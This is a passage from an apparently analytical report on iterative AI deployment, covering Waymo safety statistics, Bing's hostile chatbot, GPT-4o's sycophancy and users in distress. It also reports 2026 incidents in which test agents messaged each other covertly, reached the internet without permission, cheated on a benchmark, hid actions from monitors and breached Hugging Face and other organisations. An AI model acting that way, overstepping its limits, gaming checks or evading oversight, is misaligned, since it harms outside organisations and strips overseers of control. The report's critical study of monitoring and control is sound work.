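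By this measure, Waymo has driven far enough to support its claims about injuries but not to prove a lower death rate. At the national rate, people driving 220 million miles would have about 2.4 deaths, so average drivers would have a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding car hit stopped traffic in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another vehicle. The Waymo car was not at fault, but the human death rate includes such crashes too.

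The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who wrote about software reliability with Bev Littlewood, makes this point in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo keeps entering new cities and updating its software, so it drove some of its 220 million miles with software it no longer uses.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers also need other evidence, such as simulations, tests of particular situations and pilot studies, and that some uncertainty will remain even then. They recommend rules that change as evidence comes in, for example through scheduled safety reviews. This is similar to staged release, except that regulators also learn from each stage and revise their requirements.

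### The cost of waiting

People also die while regulators wait for better evidence. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. The following year, RAND's *The Enemy of Good* compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting for much larger improvements.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example in which self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and become about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If regulators instead wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, the total is 580,000, even though drivers then adopt the cars faster. The difference averages about 10,000 lives a year. The researchers tested 500 possible futures, and early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all of them and in the short term in most. Canadian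 Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the possible gain at thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

These results depend on the user's assumptions and are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the user has to supply the main assumptions, such as how fast automated cars will spread and improve, how much safer ordinary cars will become, and whether companies can upgrade cars already on the road. The model then estimates deaths with and without automated cars. If all 500 futures share a doubtful assumption, their agreement is less persuasive.

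One such assumption is that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer. Confirming a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's method. A company might therefore release a car it believes is slightly safer but that is actually more dangerous. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

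The argument also depends on cars improving as they drive more, and on the public tolerating the crashes along the way. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, an automated-vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the research.

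### One flaw in every copy

Cars running the same software can make the same mistake, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. In December 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both mispredicted its path as a tow truck pulled it backward. Two years later, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could normally cross junctions without working lights, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. There were so many requests at once that replies were slow, and stalled cars blocked the streets.

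The case for early release can hold even if all the cars share the same flaws. Suppose automated cars replaced all human drivers and saved 10% of the 37,000 lives lost each year, or 3,700, but a faulty update could kill 10,000 people in a day before the company withdrew it. Early release would still save lives on average if the chance of such a day was below 37% a year. Shared software also has the advantage that one correction can repair every car.

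That calculation works because the harm from even the worst day is limited, and people can still withdraw the update afterward. Nobody has established such a limit for a general AI system, and an irreversible catastrophe might leave no chance for later improvements to make up for it. A gradual rollout also protects less against a flaw that stays hidden until many copies are running and then affects all of them at once.

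Experience may also carry over less well between AI models than between cars that do similar jobs on similar roads. RAND could compare deaths involving automated cars with the known number caused by human drivers, but there is no similar figure for the harm caused by delaying a frontier model. The delay might postpone a useful medical discovery or give researchers time to find a dangerous flaw.

An AI lab could copy Waymo's order of release, starting with specialists and employees, but Waymo's measurements would be harder to copy. Waymo can compare its rate of injuries per million miles with that of human drivers, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent for a model that writes software, gives medical advice and helps build its successor.

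## What release has taught that testing missed

Without a measure like Waymo's, AI developers have to judge iterative deployment mostly by cases where users found something a lab's tests had missed. Such a case supports public release only if the lab could not have learned the same thing more easily, for example from a better test or a trial with a few hundred volunteers.

### Misuse that OpenAI did not expect

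OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the first two years in which outside developers could build on its models. Earlier research had identified dangers such as misleading political content and malicious software, and OpenAI designed its rules and detection tools around them. It later stopped hundreds of actors who wanted to use the models for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Academic tests had given little warning. Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers wanted free text.

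OpenAI did not report how long each kind of abuse lasted or how many people it reached, but admitted acting more slowly where it had no clear policy. The company changed its detection methods, developed new measures of toxic text and filtered the training data for later models.

In 2019, OpenAI named automated spam as one of the dangers of GPT-2. Real use later showed how common each kind of abuse was, which is hard to learn in a laboratory. One of the most useful lessons came from a pilot with a small number of customers. OpenAI had limited the length of the models' output because it feared long propaganda pieces. The pilot showed that these limits had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

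### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, after months of testing. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), in late summer 2022 experts began trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot. Other testers attacked the finished product or looked for ordinary shortcomings. Microsoft then gave access to people on a waiting list.

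Soon after its release, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of users gave the AI answers a thumbs-up, but that in chats of 15 or more questions the bot could become repetitive or take on a tone its designers had not intended. The company concluded that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". It soon limited users to five questions per chat and 50 a day, then raised the limits in steps. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describes one of the increases.

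Earlier tests in India weaken Microsoft's conclusion. The company had been testing chatbots there since late 2020. Fortune (2023) reported that on November 23, 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the bot had called them "irrelevant and doomed". *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) describes another user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied did not seem to know which product they meant. After the launch, Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said there had been no negative feedback of this kind, then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. A limited trial had therefore revealed similar behavior more than two months before the launch, but the people in charge apparently did not know.

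The users in the trial may also not have consented to it. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without their knowledge. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that the test bypassed a safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI. A secret trial is less informative because users who don't know they are testing something are less likely to report its faults to the right people.

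OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without more training, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later suggested that Microsoft could not have tested some real-world prompts in a laboratory, the Hong Kong cybersecurity center HKCERT reported. That is true of some prompts, but long conversations are easy to test. The next post in Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* series reported that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A random sample of 300 chats would have a 95% chance of including at least one that long, and the bot's problems started in shorter chats. By April, Microsoft had a program that simulated a user in conversations with the bot.

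The launch did teach Microsoft something about demand. People were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully foreseen.

### The update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it praise and agree with users far too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals together score the model's responses. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

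For example, suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 5, while user feedback gives them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the score, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that these users were also more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than its testers' unease and released the new version.

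OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25, and users immediately began to complain about it and mock it. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The worst of the problem lasted less than a week. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

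A milder form of the sycophancy lasted much longer. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Sam Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5, a less flattering default model, arrived in August.

After the episode, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It also promised to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when users seemed happy, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

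The A/B test was itself a small release, and it misled OpenAI because it measured approval. The full release exposed the fault partly because people could describe it in their own words. OpenAI's tone team had already described it that way, and a few hundred volunteers could have done the same.

### Users in distress

OpenAI also learned from the update that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of even a year before. This change would have been harder to discover in a laboratory.

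OpenAI's staff had seen a smaller version of this problem in 2020, when the app Replika used the company's technology to provide chatbot companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found some answers disturbing. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

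In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users but could not learn about this problem from their conversations, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material and did not yet search for signs of distress.

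OpenAI published its first estimates that October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column below applies them to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a given week | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
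| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the total could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million. The estimates are also uncertain because, when a condition is rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make up much of the count. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce about 400,000 false alarms a week, which is most of the number in the first row.

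The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, since any group of 800 million includes many people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases show that the problem can be serious, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is.

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve GPT-5's answers. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader rated 91% of the updated model's answers as acceptable, up from 77% for the August version. On conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share rose from 27% to 92%. These are OpenAI's own tests, and clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

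The low starting score also shows how little OpenAI had applied April's lesson when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress at launch. In October, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models.

### The lawsuits

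Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for weeks. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The company denied responsibility and blamed, among other things, his "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That defense is hard to reconcile with Krueger's tests in 2020.

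By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private lawsuits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and eight more states followed on October 14, alleging that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are among the best in the industry. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states coordinated, used the same lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages, so the complaints are not eight independent investigations.

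Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing the plaintiffs, announced three new suits, one of which concerns a death that came after OpenAI's improvements. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that the company alerted nobody. If a court finds these allegations accurate, they will show that the new safeguards failed in at least one serious case, but not how often they fail.

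### Which lessons needed the public

OpenAI could fairly object that faults look easy to find in hindsight. A model can misbehave in more ways than any lab can test for, and public use shows which problems are common and how people's habits change. This is a good defense of what OpenAI learned about misuse, and of its surprise at how many people wanted personal advice. It is weaker for flattery, which the company had already told its models to avoid, and for Bing's hostility, which users had reported.

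A small trial could also have revealed a lot about users in distress. At the rates OpenAI estimated, 10,000 users would include about seven people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 15 with explicit signs of suicidal intent. If the users had agreed, clinicians could have read those conversations and offered help. A trial of that size would probably miss a harm as rare as Ries's one-in-a-million bug, so developers would still learn something from a wider release.

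OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed faults the company's evaluations had missed, so it paused access, built new tests from those faults and strengthened the safeguards before restoring limited access. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, but finding the faults did not require a public launch.

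The labs have been slow to apply some lessons. Microsoft found in February 2023 that long chats could make an OpenAI model behave badly, and the episode prompted discussion inside OpenAI. Two and a half years later, after the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It has since reported better results, but in a later account of its safety work, OpenAI still described recognizing risks that become clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

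Commercial pressure can also undo what a company learned from a release. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with people. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Daily return visits had also been one of the measures on which the April update did well.

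### A fair test of the doctrine

The evidence so far compares public release with the tests a lab happened to run. A fair comparison would use the best practical alternative to release.

Before a launch, a lab could give skilled testers enough time and money to hold long simulated conversations with the model, then run a trial with several thousand volunteers who know the model is unfinished and can describe its faults in their own words. The lab would fix the faults either group found and release the model, and independent reviewers would count the serious faults that only the public discovered. If the testers and volunteers had found 18 faults and the public found two more, the case for learning through general release would depend on those two. The reviewers would also record how many people each fault affected, how long it lasted and whether it returned in the next model.

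This count would include the faults that testing catches, which outsiders rarely hear about. Without them, the record makes testing look less effective than it is. The lab would also need to count the benefits people miss while a release is delayed.

A little more testing might have revealed some of what the public discovered. To measure this, labs could choose some updates at random for an extra month of tests, then compare how many serious faults appeared after release in those updates and in the rest. OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so several labs would have to pool their results to get an answer in a reasonable time.

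## The 2026 incidents: failures that came before release

Better tests would have caught several of the faults that the public found in chatbots, but testing can also do harm. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers while the two companies were testing the models' capabilities. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

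### From the first message to the break-in

During training runs in May and June, OpenAI's agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, although the company had allowed neither in many of those runs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
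| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity crashes a shared service. Security staff close one known route and later rebuild the service, which erases the messages |
| July 8 | Agents in restarted cybersecurity tests set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
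| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and staff connect them to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

METR examined the attack with Redwood Research, another independent research group, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

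The agents were trying to do well on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program also checked how they got it. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning.

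Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs before the attack. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating, even though another team had seen some of this communication in late May. They therefore repaired the service without addressing the agent behavior that had caused the outage, and the agents were back online within three days. A rule like IMVU's would have kept the tests stopped until someone found the cause.

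Outsiders have examined the attack more closely than the missed warnings. METR and Redwood wrote 91 pages about the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period leaves out the roughly five weeks when someone at OpenAI had noticed the problem and nobody stopped it.

### Breaches at Anthropic

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest breach occurring in April. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that one of the models, Mythos 5, had produced a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

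These breaches were smaller than the attack on Hugging Face, but they show that the problem was not unique to OpenAI. They also show how an evaluation can go wrong without an ingenious escape. If testers wrongly believe a test is sealed off, a model can attack a real company while doing roughly what they asked.

### Why caution at release was not enough

A rule requiring labs to test models before release would not have prevented these incidents, because the harm came from the tests. Such a rule could even add to the danger. OpenAI runs cybersecurity evaluations partly to decide what safeguards a model will need when customers use it, and it ran these with fewer safeguards than its products have, to see what the models could do. Hugging Face therefore had less protection from an unreleased model than the public had from ChatGPT.

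OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during the same kind of evaluation by a factor of more than 100. The company had been using programs to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble in many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

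That estimate should carry less weight as a forecast. During the investigation, OpenAI made its monitor better at detecting the kinds of behavior that occurred in the incident, so the monitor has an advantage when OpenAI replays that incident. The company acknowledges that future incidents may look different.

The Atlas missiles that exploded in their silos did so during tests, and safety engineers learned to treat a dangerous test as an operation with its own hazards and safeguards. An AI company that wants more evidence before release has to do the same, or its caution will lead it to run a larger number of dangerous tests.

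### The pauses of August

OpenAI stopped the evaluations in July, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, and paused much of the research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

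OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July incident, use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. When the monitoring system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they should pause the activity.

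Anthropic described its own measures on August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity evaluations run with outside testing firms and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that the company said it made this last decision independently of any security incident, which is compatible with earlier reports that it had security concerns.

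### Amodei's proposal

On September 12 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, which it could take alone.

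The other two steps address a problem the pauses had exposed. When one lab stops to repair its safeguards, it alone loses time, while its rivals keep working and may be running the same risk. OpenAI later said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Shared rules would reduce that disadvantage, but only if each company could check that the others were obeying them, so the first step is more important than it looks.

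OpenAI took a similar position in September, promising to work with other labs on voluntary standards and to argue for international ones that would determine "when and how development should slow or stop". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield says that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change people see. He wants governments to set enforceable limits instead.

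### A second escape and a shelved model

On September 20, eight days after Amodei's essay, an OpenAI research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models that day and resumed them on October 1.

During the pause, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Caution at the moment of release worked as intended here. OpenAI found a fault it considered serious and gave up the launch.

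Scientists welcomed the decision but disliked how much it depended on the company. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Science Media Centre that such choices should not rest solely on a voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and said nobody would ask whether the manufacturer should sell such a car.

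Baronchelli added that groups of agents can behave in ways that testing each agent alone does not predict, which fits what happened in July. He would slow the deployment of such systems and continue the research needed to understand them. This remedy fits the incident less well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a research program. A faulty product usually endangers few people before its release, but an agent that can escape its research environment needs strong controls during research too.

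OpenAI soon resumed releasing models. Its *Safety* page lists a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and a cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, on November 5.

### Safety cases for training

On September 28, the day of the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed moving the burden of proof earlier, so that a lab would need structured safety documents, and ideally a full safety case, to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

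Requiring a safety case for training would address the main weakness of release rules, since it would cover models that never leave the company. Such a case is harder to write than one for a finished product, because training changes the system it describes. OpenAI's investigation found that during one training run that contributed to the model behind the July attack, agents communicated without permission more and more often and increasingly probed the systems around them. A case that was sound at the start of that run could have been wrong by the middle. The lab would have to decide beforehand which results would make it stop, and update its evidence as the run continued.

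OpenAI acknowledges that complex new behavior can also emerge at each level of capability. For now, the company judges its own documents. They would work like a safety case in aviation or nuclear power only if someone outside the company could reject them.

### Training resumes

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This conclusion does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit.

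Outside reviewers METR and Redwood reported further problems on October 22. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In a lawsuit that ITPro reported in November, California alleges 80 incidents of loss of control. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one incident can affect several organizations, and no court has yet tested the state's claim.

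OpenAI said in its November 18 post that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It also described Control Room, a system that can stop a research workload within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家 reported. Deciding whether to give that order can take much longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If the agents' 17,000 recorded events at Hugging Face had been spread evenly over 48 hours, about 350 would have occurred in that hour. OpenAI wants the system to shut down the most serious cases automatically.

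Under their current agreements, outside assessors may not detect the kind of failure that came before July. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. One team's observation in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July, and assessors who could read staff messages might notice such a gap. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

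### Two readings of the same year

On one reading, iteration worked. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI published a detailed account within six weeks, called the incident a "warning shot", and used it to set requirements for monitoring, isolation and stopping a run. The failures were recoverable, in that people noticed them, could largely repair them and survived to learn from them. They also led to stronger rules than years of argument had.

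If this reading is right, later incidents should be shorter and smaller even though the models are more capable. The labs should usually discover them before the victims do, and faults that a lab claims to have fixed should not recur.

The other reading is that the labs wrote their rules after the accident, as aviators did in the fly-fix-fly era. OpenAI already had monitors that could probably have caught the agents, but it extended them to these evaluations only after the attack. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Even if the routes the agents used are closed, a more capable model might try others. David Robinson's essay against trial and error appeared in October, after both of OpenAI's pauses, so the new rules had not reassured him.

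People who hold this view should expect each large gain in ability to bring a kind of failure that current rules do not cover. They should also expect the harm to tend to grow, and outsiders to keep discovering some of the failures first.

The record since July partly supports both the case for iteration and the case for caution. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert at OpenAI. In September, OpenAI stopped its most capable models on the day of the escape, and no one has reported comparable damage from it. But a research model had again reached the internet, two months after the company began strengthening its controls to prevent that. Before training resumed, agents also broke out in OpenAI's own exercise. This supports the case for iteration in one respect, because OpenAI found those weaknesses deliberately, but it also shows how much the earlier repairs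 had missed.

Counting survivable incidents cannot rule out an irreversible disaster. Under the calculation used for clean test records, 80 incidents without such a disaster would be consistent with a rate of up to about 3.7% per incident. The true rate for today's models is probably far lower because they lack the means to do that much damage, but this reason becomes weaker as models improve.

The July attack stayed small because the agents were trying to get a better score, left a long written record, and reasoned in words that investigators could read. Better monitoring will help as long as those conditions hold. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. At the end of November, OpenAI proposed that labs should have to show they can still monitor their models before passing the first shared capability limit. A lab that could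 no longer monitor its models might not notice the next failure in time to learn from it.

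## Safety, data or revenue: the motives for early release

OpenAI was releasing new models again within weeks of its autumn pause. The company argues that each release helps it make the next system safer. A release also brings in data and money, and former employees have accused OpenAI of putting commercial goals first.

### The data flywheel

A data flywheel is a loop in which people's use of a product yields data that improve it, and the improvement brings more use. For a chatbot, the loop has five steps:

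1. People talk to the chatbot, and the company stores the conversations.
2. Some users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or pick the better of two answers.
3. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer.
4. Through reinforcement learning, the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly.
5. The better chatbot attracts more users, who supply more conversations and ratings.

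In the third step, the reward model gives each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is commonly 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

Trainers working for OpenAI ranked the answers used to build the first ChatGPT, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the launch announcement, so a lab can get preference data without a public release. Users' ratings cost less and cover more subjects, but they can mislead, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o learned to flatter people. Collecting more biased ratings measures the bias more precisely but does not remove it.

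### Whose conversations the companies may use

OpenAI explains its rules in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic has two pages titled *Is my data used for model training?*, one for consumers and one for business customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | May train on conversations unless the user opts out | May train on conversations if the user's training setting is on |
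| Business accounts and the API | Does not train on them by default | Does not train on them by default |
| Conversations a user rates | May train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out | May train on the whole conversation, which it keeps for up to five years |
| Private chats | Does not train on Temporary Chats | Does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude |

OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* lists Plus and Pro subscribers alongside free users, so paying for a personal account does not change the default.

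Anthropic used to be stricter about training on users' data. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out training on users' private material unless they gave feedback on it or the company flagged it for a safety review. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) quotes a statement from that June in which the company said it had never trained its generative models on customers' data.

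In August 2025 Anthropic asked its consumer users for permission to train on their new and resumed chats. Existing users eventually had until October 8 to decide, after which they had to choose before continuing. If users agreed, Anthropic would keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as a choice that users control, but *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* reported that the switch in the pop-up was already set to "On", so anyone who simply clicked "Accept" agreed. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) classifies the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

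Anthropic said the data from the change would help it detect scams and abuse with fewer false alarms, and would make future models better at coding and reasoning. Both reasons are plausible, but the 2024 terms already let Anthropic train its safety tools on flagged conversations. The change mainly added ordinary conversations, which are more useful for improving the product.

### When data keep a company ahead

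The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argued in a 2020 *Harvard Business Review* article that customer data give a company a lasting advantage only under certain conditions. The data must add a lot to the product's value, keep adding value as they accumulate, and stay relevant. Improvements based on the data must also be hard for rivals to copy.

Returns from additional data often diminish. Patrick Bajari and colleagues tested this in 2019 with Amazon's sales forecasts. A longer sales history made a product's forecast more accurate, but each extra week helped less than the one before. Data on more products of the same kind made almost no difference.

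Collecting more ratings also brings diminishing returns. With 10,000 independent ratings, a company can estimate the share of users who prefer one answer to within about one percentage point, but it needs a million to get within a tenth of a point. So for common requests, a small lab can learn nearly as much as a large one.

A company with many users, however, will see rare requests far more often than a small rival does, as with Ries's one-in-a-million bug.

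Anthropic's success suggests that the loop matters less than its name implies. The company built models that competed with OpenAI's while hardly training on users' chats. Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, yet by mid-2026 Anthropic was earning more revenue than OpenAI. Much of that money came from businesses, whose conversations neither company trains on by default. These customers can still help improve a model, for example by complaining when it fails, and their payments pay for the computing power to train the next one.

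### The launch of ChatGPT

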